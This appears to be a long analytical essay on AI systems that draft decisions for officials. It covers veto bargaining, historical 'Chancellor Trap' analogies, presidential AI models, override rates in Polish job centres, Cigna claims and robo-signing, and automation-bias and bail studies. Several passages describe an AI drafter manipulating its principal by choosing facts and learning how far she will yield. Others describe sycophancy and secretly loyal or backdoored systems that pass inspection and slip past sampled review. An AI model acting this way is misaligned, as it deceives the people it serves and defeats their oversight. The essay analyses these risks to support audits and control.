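The row for −5 shows that the fallback needn't suit the drafter. Suppose a refusal would shut down systems the city needs and leave spending 5 million too low. The drafter would hate that outcome even more than the mayor would, but he still gets 5, because the result depends on how much the mayor would mind it.

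A city with its own budget staff can refuse the system's draft and write another within a week. Once those staff have left without being replaced, refusing the draft may stop permits and delay wages. The fallback then moves from 1 towards 5 or 8, and the value of the veto falls from 5 to 1 or 0. The city charter still gives the mayor the right to refuse, so reading it would not reveal the change.

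Real officeholders can also amend a draft, which the basic model rules out. Suppose that rewriting the budget would be as much trouble for the mayor as 2 million of unwanted spending. She would reject any proposal above 2 million, and the drafter would have to offer her 2 million even with the fallback at 5 million. Staff who can write a budget therefore protect her even in years when they don't write one. If they lose the skill and rewriting becomes more trouble for her than 5 million of unwanted spending, she loses that protection.

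A rival drafter also helps, but how much depends on his preferences. If his ideal is 4 and the fallback is 5, he offers 4 and she gains only 1. If his ideal is −4, the two drafters have to compete for her signature, and their proposals move towards 0. A second AI system trained on the same records, or bought from the same supplier, is likely to resemble the rival at 4 more than the rival at −4.

The drafter's position is even stronger if he also selects the facts. Suppose refusal would leave last year's budget in force, at 1, but the file omits the rule that keeps it in force and describes the expensive renewal at length. The mayor then thinks the fallback is 5 and signs a proposal at 5, though every figure in the draft may be accurate.

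In the model, the drafter knows exactly how much she will tolerate, but a human drafter has to guess. If he asks for too much, she refuses, and if he is cautious, he leaves her better off than he needed to. An AI system with a record of everything she has signed or sent back could guess much more accurately. She might then never refuse anything, while getting the worst terms she would accept. She would also never refuse anything if a faithful system used the same record to draft what she wants.

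Whether an AI system would exploit her like this depends on how its developers trained it. A system that always drafts the option with the highest score would propose 6 every time, and she would reject it whenever the fallback was better. If its developers rewarded it only for drafts that she signs, it would have no reason to move away from 0. The danger comes from rewarding it both for signed drafts and for something else, such as sales of the supplier's other products. It could then learn to move as far toward 6 as she will accept, even if no one told it to bargain.

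### The Chancellor Trap

Niu treats the Ming secretaries as a case of the "Chancellor Trap," in which checking becomes too burdensome for a ruler and real authority passes to whoever controls the flow of documents, the drafts and the measures of success. Niu argues that rulers today are likely to enter the trap voluntarily, because AI could make their work more efficient and they have more to read than anyone can.

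The theory draws on three Chinese dynasties, each with a different weakness. In the Qin case, from the late third century BCE, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him which it was. Some agreed with Zhao Gao, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and after that everyone at court knew they could be punished for contradicting him.

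After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports first and hold others back, and according to a later official history, their office became stronger than the chancellor's. Niu points out that they didn't need to forge anything. If a report of famine arrives after the emperor has approved a military campaign, it can't affect his decision.

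The Ming case is an example of the power that comes from writing the draft. Niu compares it to language models that write for officials, and compares the Tang messengers to retrieval and ranking. Both comparisons are close because the work is nearly the same in each.

The Qin comparison is weaker. Niu likens Zhao Gao to a common method of training language models, in which people rate the answers and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. This can make a model sycophantic, so that it agrees with users even when they are wrong. But the Qin officials sided with Zhao Gao, the chancellor, against an emperor who was right. A sycophantic system would have agreed with the emperor whether he was right or wrong. A mayor with such a system is badly informed, which is a serious problem, but she isn't a figurehead. She has a lot of counterfactual influence, because the drafts change whenever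 her opinions do.

Niu then looks for signs of the trap in present-day data from ten advanced industrial democracies, covering 2016 to 2024. Niu tests whether more digital administrations have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. The records come from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from news reports and other public sources. Niu measures digital administration with the Online Service Index, the part of a United Nations e-government survey that rates the range and sophistication of online public services. Niu compares each country with itself over time, using the previous year's index and allowing for a steady trend.

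Recorded failures became less likely as the index rose. The main estimate is −1.004 (standard error 0.498). On the index's usual scale of 0 to 1, when the index was 0.1 higher, a country's chance of having any recorded incident that year was about ten percentage points lower. A second method gave −6.337 (standard error 3.190), so the odds were roughly half as high for the same rise. This method could use only six of the countries, because the other four had a recorded incident either every year or never.

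Niu also found that countries with rising education and skill levels tended to gain more AI workers, though this estimate was also imprecise (0.492, with a standard error of 0.261). The number of incidents per million people barely changed with the online index (−0.018, with a standard error of 0.124). Niu concludes that digital administration affects whether failures become public at all, but has no clear effect on their number once they do.

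These results are fragile. With ten countries, a conventional 95 per cent interval around the main estimate runs from a fall of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about one. The UN publishes its index every two years, so each country's eight yearly observations rest on about four separate readings. The model of incidents per million is meant to cover only years in which a country had an incident, but Niu reports all 80 observations for it. Some of those years must have had no incident, because otherwise the first two models would have had no variation to explain. The contrast between whether failures appear and how many appear therefore has little support.

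### Fewer failures or fewer reports

Even if the main estimate is right, digital administrations may either deal with AI failures internally, so that the public never hears of them, or be better run and have fewer failures. Both would leave fewer failures on the public record. Niu concedes that the data cannot rule out the second explanation and calls the study a "plausibility probe".

Niu leans towards concealment as the explanation for a quiet record because of two scandals. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove it wrong. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and families it flagged found it almost impossible to clear themselves. Both countries had highly digital governments, and in both the harm built up for a long time before an official inquiry.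 These cases prove that a quiet record can conceal serious failures, but they can't show how often it does. We know about them only because they became public, and a country whose system worked well for ten years would never have had an inquiry.

The measures also match the theory only loosely. The index rates online services for citizens, and a government can have an excellent tax website while its officials write every decision themselves. The incident database includes failures by private companies, such as driverless car accidents, which a digital civil service has little power to keep out of the news. The pandemic may also have affected both measures, because many governments moved services online in a hurry at a time when newspapers had more pressing news than faulty software.

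An independent check of decisions would distinguish between the two explanations better than any count of scandals. Suppose auditors draw 1,000 benefit decisions at random each year and rework them from the original records. If press reports fall by half while the error rate stays at 5 per cent, the administration has become better at keeping its failures out of the press. If the error rate also falls, to 2 per cent, it has become better at making decisions. The auditors would have to collect the records themselves rather than rely on the system's files.

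So the study adds little to the case for the Chancellor Trap, which rests mainly on the history and the logic of the veto. Both depend on whose preferences the drafts express, whether or not the drafter wants to take power. In an AI system, somebody has to choose those preferences.

### A president's model of his own opinions

The officeholder may be the person who chooses. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI could greatly strengthen the president of the United States against the officials who are supposed to obey him. He starts from the theory of the unitary executive, whose supporters note that the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in "a President" and infer that the president must control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein thinks the practical obstacle to such control has always been greater than the legal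 one. One person cannot supervise nearly 3 million employees, and even a very studious president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues. President Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen.

Rozenshtein's solution to the president's problem is "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Rozenshtein describes the idea as a warning. Agencies would run their memos and recommendations through the model to see whether the president would approve. It could supply a presidential opinion on subjects the president may never have thought about, such as wetland permits or the labelling of organic food. To keep it accurate, staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and correct it where he disagreed.

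Goldsmith's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a conversation with Rozenshtein, a fellow law professor, who describes officials having to consult an AI "oracle" before they can put any policy into effect. He expects it to matter most in the routine rulings that make up nearly all of the executive branch's work by volume, such as those on benefits, immigration and import fees. An administration could run every asylum application through a scoring model and make the model as strict or as generous as the president liked. The administration would still need people, partly because a court would probably insist that a human represent the government.

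The figureheads here are the lower officials. An asylum officer would still sign each ruling, but replacing the officer would not change it, while a different president would change thousands of rulings. The mayor would gain roughly the same power if a system loyal to her drafted every permit for the city's clerks. Goldsmith asks why such control by the president would be bad, since voters elected the president and not the officials. Rozenshtein replies that people should imagine a president they oppose having the same power. He also doubts that one election expresses everything the public wants, and thinks Congress and a partly independent civil service may express some of it better.

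More specifically, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter argue in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) that human officials may refuse an unlawful order, partly because a later president might have them prosecuted for obeying it. Officials also leak, and the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. AI systems have no such reason to resist unless somebody builds it in, and governments will design them to keep secrets. An official who only signs what the oracle has cleared can still resign or go to the press, but he may not have seen enough of the case to know that he should.

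Much of this is still a forecast. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that advanced AI had not yet transformed the executive branch, and that government adopts software slowly. Rozenshtein's main example of current practice is DOGE, the Trump administration's efficiency office, which used one of Meta's open models to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email. In the later conversation, he said he didn't know how far that work had got and called the office "a sort of shambles".

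Goldsmith raises the harder objection that the president may have no stable preference for the model to learn. He also doubts that the government could build such a system within three to five years, and notes that officials often discover facts in their discussions that the president never knew. A sensible president might therefore prefer several models at different levels, trained on the judgment of people he has chosen for their expertise. Rozenshtein answers that the model only has to represent the president better than the present bureaucracy does, which is a low standard for obscure decisions that no political appointee is watching. He thinks even a 10 per cent gain in presidential control would be important.

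That answer is persuasive about the lower officials but less so about the president, because when a model supplies opinions he never held, somebody has to decide what those opinions are. Suppose the model clears a million decisions a year and he reviews ten a week, or 520 a year. An agency that makes 1 per cent of the decisions contributes about five to his sample. If the model misjudges a tenth of that agency's cases, he will see one of the mistakes about once every two years. The rest of that agency's decisions will follow what the people who trained the model took his preferences to be.

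The Tang emperors also wanted to bypass a slow bureaucracy, and they became dependent on the faster channel. One of Rozenshtein's scenarios has the same result. A military AI detects an intrusion into the electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning and, under authority granted in advance, disables the attacker's networks within three minutes. The president, though commander in chief, takes no part in this serious military operation and hears about it at breakfast.

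In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that Rozenshtein has the direction wrong, and that the greater power would come from sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office that advises the president. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, sketches a central interface connected to separate AI agents, perhaps one for each major department, which would draw on classified and public data. If the agents keep separate records, a fact invented by one is less likely to spread to the others.

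This arrangement puts the president in the Ming emperor's place. Separate agents would give him several sources, much as a constitutional king had newspapers as well as ministers. But if he sees only the central interface's version of their reports, whoever configures that interface decides which disagreements reach him. DiNapoli asks whether a president who defers to the model would be abdicating his duties. Government lawyers have long held that a president cannot delegate some acts, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. A president who signs a bill because the model recommends it has formally obeyed that rule. The law on delegation is much clearer about who must sign a bill than about how he must decide whether to sign it.

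### Systems with a hidden loyalty

Officials who resented TrumpGPT's rulings would at least know whose wishes it was meant to apply, and Congress could ask to see how it worked. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are also concerned about AI systems with secret loyalties. Such a system appears to serve the institution that uses it, but a developer or other insider has built it to advance the interests of one person or a small group. If people use it to help build later systems, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

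Drafting would suit a system of this kind because it could behave faithfully nearly all the time. Suppose it serves the mayor with a congruence of 0.9 on 195 of her 200 papers, and drafts the other five to suit its hidden master, with a congruence of zero. The average congruence falls only to about 0.88. If she checks 22 papers at random, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of the five is among them. Even if she does check one of the five, she may find no evidence in the file that anything is wrong.

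A mayor whose AI system is secretly loyal to someone else has made no bargain with that person, as a front would have, and can honestly swear that nobody tells her what to do. That person doesn't need to know her, and he keeps control even if she loses the next election, provided her successor keeps the same software.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a danger that could arise, and do not claim to have found such a system in use in a government. Because such a system would be hard to detect, it is hard to say how likely the danger is. O'Keefe and colleagues include the same problem in their open questions about government purchasing, asking how anyone could be confident that an AI system has no "backdoor" that makes it act unlawfully under certain conditions. Inspecting a system before purchase may not reveal a backdoor, because the system can pass every test that doesn't include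 the condition that triggers it. If a city can redo a random sample of decisions from its own records, using people or software with no connection to the supplier, it has a chance of noticing that the five odd papers all favour the same person.

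## How often officials and executives overrule the machine

Organisations that rely on automated recommendations usually stress that a person has the final say. One way to test this claim is to count how often that person changes the result. Few organisations publish this count, and those that do tend to report very low numbers.

### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups. Eight of its 24 inputs, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and a clerk filled in the other 16 after an interview. The group determined what help a person could apply for. Roughly a third were in the lowest group, which shut them out of most programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

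Clerks could overrule the program but did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, or about one in 170, according to labour ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018) in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Jędrzej Niklas gives a rougher figure, just under one in 100, in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Yet the ministry also reported that 49.3 per cent of clerks had changed a result at least once. Both ministry figures can be true because in 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every clerk, so a clerk who overruled the program at the average rate would do so once or twice across their whole caseload.

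Clerks had reasons to leave the result alone. Anyone who changed it had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and saw a green warning on the screen that the system registered every change. According to Niklas, most clerks simply lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less.

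The low rate understates how much the clerks decided, because they chose how to enter the answers. Applicants never saw the list of permitted answers, which had no entry for homelessness. One clerk told the researchers that for a homeless applicant she ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was having no address, and poor "self-presentation" if she thought it was hygiene. Every answer carried a score, so two clerks could send the same person to different groups without either overruling the program. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), a later article by the same researchers, found that clerks who disliked the algorithm seldom corrected it openly and worked around it instead.

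Not every override corrected an error. The ministry's training material told clerks that they could change a result if a person's attitude seemed not to match his answers, since officials expected the unemployed to lie to get better help. Some of the 0.58 per cent may therefore have been sound scores that clerks changed out of suspicion. Niklas reports that staff in other offices adjusted results to suit what the unemployed person hoped for. In many areas the computer's result was final, and in others it was one part of a wider assessment. The national average does not show these differences. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that policy, management, professional norms and the technology itself all affect whether caseworkers really oversee such a program, and that earlier research had concentrated too much on the limits of human thinking.

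Poland's profiling system ended in June 2019, and the override rate had little to do with it. The Supreme Audit Office had found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 80 per cent of local job centres wanted it changed. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. By the time profiling ended, it had become a routine procedure, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*.

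### 1.2 seconds per claim

In many American states, a health insurer must have a doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. Cigna, which covers or administers plans for about 18 million people, built a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software compares incoming claims with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers each test or treatment acceptable. It sends claims that don't match to a company doctor to sign.

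Citing internal documents, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds. Doctors signed in batches, so the average doesn't mean that anyone looked at each claim for that long.

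Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also says the system is meant to speed up the approval of necessary care.

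Even if the figure is right, it measures the doctors' effort, not how often they agreed with the software. Nobody outside the company knows how many flagged claims the doctors decided to pay, so the override rate is not publicly known. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. If so, spending longer on each claim would have helped only when the mistake was visible in the codes, because the doctors had no way to learn why another doctor had ordered the test.

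Cost explains much of this. Former executives told ProPublica that having a nurse and a doctor review a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. Cigna had therefore been paying such claims without examining them. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. Its staff estimated that this would turn more than 17,800 paid claims a year into denials and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Nobody had applied medical judgment to those claims before the change, and former employees said nobody did afterwards. The people who edited the list decided the outcomes, and having a different doctor sign the denials would have changed few of them, if any.

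Spending five minutes on each of Dopke's 121,000 claims would have taken about 10,000 hours, or the full-time work of some 30 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Language models could create the same problem in offices with far more varied work. A mayor who has 400 hours a year for reading can spend two hours on each of 200 papers. If an AI system drafts 2,000 papers of the same quality for her, she has 12 minutes for each.

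Patients' appeals give some idea of how many denials were wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though the test had revealed that he was deficient. An outside reviewer overruled both Cigna doctors seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so even if four out of five appeals succeeded, they would correct only 4 per cent of the denials.

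That success rate comes from a different part of Cigna's business. According to ProPublica, the chair of a House of Representatives committee noted in a 2023 request for documents that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance and won about 80 per cent of those appeals. The appeals reversed about 16 per cent of all the refusals. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80 per cent rate can't be applied to refusals that weren't appealed.

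The lawsuit is still running. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits, but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the trial is currently scheduled for November 2027. No court has yet decided whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate or whether reviews that fast would be unlawful.

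### Foreclosure affidavits in 2010

Before AI could draft decisions, people already signed large numbers of them without reading them. In much of the United States, a lender that wants to repossess a house must go to court, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit from an employee who swears to know the facts. After the housing market collapsed, mortgage companies needed far more of these affidavits than their staff could check. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which is about one a minute throughout every working day. He admitted that he had no personal knowledge of much of what he swore to and that he often signed without a notary present.

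The practice, which became known as robo-signing, came to light because homeowners' lawyers questioned signers under oath. In September 2010 GMAC halted evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon suspended foreclosures. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

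Many of the borrowers had stopped paying, so a false affidavit could lead to the same result as an honest one. Anyone who judges a signature only by its results will therefore have trouble explaining what was wrong with these. A court relies on an affidavit because the signer is supposed to have checked the facts. If nobody has, the court can't tell a borrower who defaulted from one whose payments the bank lost, because the affidavit reads the same in both cases. There were more affidavits to sign than the signers could check, and this happened without AI.

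### Why a low override rate proves little

Two officers who each overrule an AI system on 20 of 1,000 recommendations have the same approval rate, 98 per cent, but may catch very different numbers of errors. If 30 of the recommendations are wrong, an officer who reads the files might catch 18 errors with her 20 overrides. An officer who picks 20 files at random to look careful would catch 0.6 errors on average, with a 54 per cent chance of catching none.

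The table is based on the assumption that overruling a wrong recommendation corrects it and overruling a correct one creates an error. The last column shows how many errors each reviewer would find if a supervisor planted 50 among the files.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Correct results spoiled | Wrong decisions left | Planted errors found, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
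| Careful officer | 2% | 18 | 2 | 14 | 30 |
| Random officer | 2% | 0.6 | 19.4 | 48.8 | 1 |

The careful officer more than halves the number of wrong decisions. The officer who overrules the machine at random makes things worse than having no officer at all, though their records look the same. If a regulator required both to overrule the machine more often, the careful officer's results would probably improve, but the other's would certainly get worse.

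This system is right 97 per cent of the time, so a perfect officer would overrule it only 3 per cent of the time. The Polish rate of 0.58 per cent could therefore reflect good oversight of a very accurate program, though the auditors' findings make that hard to believe. It could also mean that clerks had stopped checking the results, or that they chose the answers to get the group they wanted. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which results were wrong.

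Errors sometimes become known later by accident, and an auditor can find others by redoing a random sample of decisions. Planting errors deliberately is quicker. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that occasionally add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag. Even a few planted errors can usually distinguish the careful officer from the random one. With five, the careful officer would miss all of them about 1 per cent of the time, and the random officer about 90 per cent.

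A supervisor who tests an officer by planting errors also has to count how many sound recommendations she rejects, because an officer who rejects everything would find every planted error. The errors need to resemble the mistakes the system actually makes, including documents missing from the file, because a reviewer who reads only the first page could catch a misspelled name or an impossible date. The supervisor must also withdraw the errors before they affect anyone. Even then, the test measures only whether the officer can detect factual errors. It can't measure whether she would have chosen different priorities, because many political choices have no right answer to check her decision against.

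### Wrong advice from language models

Experimenters use the same method when they plant mistakes in AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed the cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, but half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice.

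The drop of 12 points is an average over six cases, three of which had no planted error. If the doctors' scores did not drop on those three, they lost about 23 points on each of the others, a little over a quarter of the marks they would otherwise have earned. The bad advice did harm, but the doctors were plainly still thinking for themselves. Half of the advice was wrong, so an alert doctor had repeated chances to become suspicious, whereas an officeholder whose system errs three times in 1,000 has hardly any. The model in the trial is also several generations old by now.

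In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had not altered. Everyone could then revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident than those who talked to colleagues, and their forecasts were worse.

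This evidence is weaker than it looks. The forecasts concerned one company's shares, so whether the more optimistic group looked accurate would depend on how the stock did that month. The rise in confidence is harder to explain by luck. A chatbot's single fluent analysis may leave an executive more certain than she would be after hearing her colleagues give different forecasts. She still decides on the final number herself, so the chatbot's influence is hard to count as either following or overruling it.

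*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of people ceding judgment to a language model, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time has an AI draft a public comment. The person still knows how to write such a comment, but the one on the public record fails to express their view.

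The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a user really valued, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's grades fell within one level of a human's. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users handed over moral judgments or important actions to a severe degree less often, though each happened in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

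Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner and appeared to send the answer word for word. Others told the chatbot that it knew better than they did, or asked its permission for everyday decisions. The researchers also looked for signs of harm, such as a user's regret that a message "wasn't me". They found such signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They regard this as a lower bound, since users who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

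These rates can't be applied to public office. Around 40 per cent of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had at least moderate potential for disempowerment. The figure was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The researchers didn't report on officials separately. They also assessed each conversation on its own, whereas an officeholder might lose control through several years of sensible requests.

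Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, which is another reason not to treat an official's satisfaction as evidence of control. The share of such conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. They add that deference isn't harmful in itself, since people defer to doctors for good reasons, and that the harm depends on whether the person ends up believing or doing something that conflicts with her own values.

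### People who resist the machine

Several good studies have not found the blind obedience that critics of automation often expect. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants judged a teacher's future with the help of a prediction. In all three, including one with 1,345 civil servants, participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm followed it no more than those who believed it came from a human expert.

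In the second experiment, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, regardless of who gave it. The researchers call this selective adherence. It seriously weakens human review as a way to remove a machine's biases, because an official who shares a bias will tend to accept the results that reflect it and override others. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

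In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose between relying on an algorithm's forecasts and relying on a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. An official who reacted this way would overrule the system often and have a great deal of influence, but the public would get worse decisions. The finding also qualifies the idea that people stop checking a reliable adviser. One visible blunder can reduce trust in a system more than its record justifies, so its user may go from checking it too little to checking it too much.

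The best evidence of people correctly overruling a machine comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and a program shows them a risk score. For a time, the program miscalculated some scores unnoticed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the displayed scores with the scores it should have shown. Workers had been less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

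The call workers had no special training in spotting bad scores, but they had spoken to the person making the report and could look at the family's records, so the errors conflicted with what they already knew. Cigna's doctors, if the former employees are right, had no such independent information. Having it seems to matter more for the quality of oversight than whether people tend to trust computers in general.

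### Who gets the blame

An attentive officer who suspects an error may still sign. Let p be her estimate of the probability that the machine is wrong, and suppose that an official who overrules it and turns out to be mistaken suffers k times as much blame as one who follows it into a mistake. If she follows it, her expected blame is p. If she overrules it, her expected blame is k(1 − p). She protects herself by overruling only when

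p > k/(1 + k)

An official who would be blamed equally for wrongly overruling the machine and for wrongly accepting its decision will overrule it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override would bring her four times as much blame, she needs to be 80 per cent sure that the machine is wrong, and if nine times as much, 90 per cent sure. A Polish clerk also had to write a justification for each override, which raised the threshold further. Her low override rate could therefore reflect a sensible fear of blame, without any automation bias. In that case, training her to be more vigilant would help her notice more errors, but she would still approve them.

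Experiments with mock jurors suggest that k is greater than 1 in medicine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had missed the bleed too, compared with about 73 per cent when the AI had spotted it and the radiologist had disagreed. The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions.

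Some of that difference is reasonable, because a warning is evidence, and a doctor who ignores good evidence may deserve more blame than one who never had it. But the jurors knew that this warning was right, while the radiologist had to tell it apart from many false alarms. An official who correctly overrules a machine gets much less attention, because no harm occurs and nobody sues.

Following the machine isn't always safe either. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect the reputation of a machine and its makers by absorbing the blame.

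One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had little chance to practise because of automation. They made serious mistakes, and public discussion concentrated on those much more than on a design that handed control back to them just when it was hardest to use. Elish argues that the pilots were held responsible out of proportion to the control they had, not that they did nothing wrong.

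The same officer can be blamed at one time for overruling the machine and at another for following it. Her supervisor ordinarily questions her only when she departs from a recommendation, so she follows them. After a scandal, investigators ask why she signed 10,000 of them. She could have avoided that blame only by repeatedly overruling the machine and risking her supervisor's questions. Her employer has little reason to warn her, because it has benefited from her speed.

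The person who signs a decision may not be the one who pays for it. The largest mortgage companies paid for the 2012 settlement, and the defendants in the California case are Cigna companies, not their doctors. But the refusal van Terheyden received carried Cheryl Dopke's name, while the people who had decided which tests to put on the list didn't have to sign it. ProPublica published her name with her tally of denials.

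## Judges who rule on AI advice and AI drafts

Judges were taking advice from software long before language models could draft a ruling. In many American courts, a program scores arrested people on the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a judge sees the score before deciding whether to release them until trial. The best-studied programs add up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, and they don't draft rulings for the judge to sign. These programs are much weaker than today's AI systems, but the research on them covers many real decisions by judges who had the legal power to reject the advice.

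### Bail scores in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without payment the default for defendants with a low or moderate score. The release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The median judge released 37 per cent of them without payment, and so overruled the default about two thirds of the time.

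Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied more than a million Kentucky cases, found that even this small effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found something similar in felony sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they seemed to use the scores less over time, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had departed from release recommendations up to 66 per cent of the time, according to *Judging Risk*.

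These judges departed from the advice far more often than the Polish clerks, who overruled their program in 0.58 per cent of cases. No supervisor reviewed each departure, and the judges had a reason to distrust advice to release. A judge may be named in the newspapers if someone she frees commits a murder, but nobody can show that a person she kept in jail would have behaved well.

Blame may also explain why recommendations affect judges. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research in which adding a recommendation changed judges' bail decisions even though the algorithm's prediction stayed the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant, but they could perhaps expect more sympathy for a bad outcome if they had followed official advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became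 much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Defendants' behaviour hardly changed.

### Overrides that made decisions worse

A high override rate is good evidence that judges kept real authority, but it doesn't show that they used it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled the program in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it would have released and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained, the latter figure according to the NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

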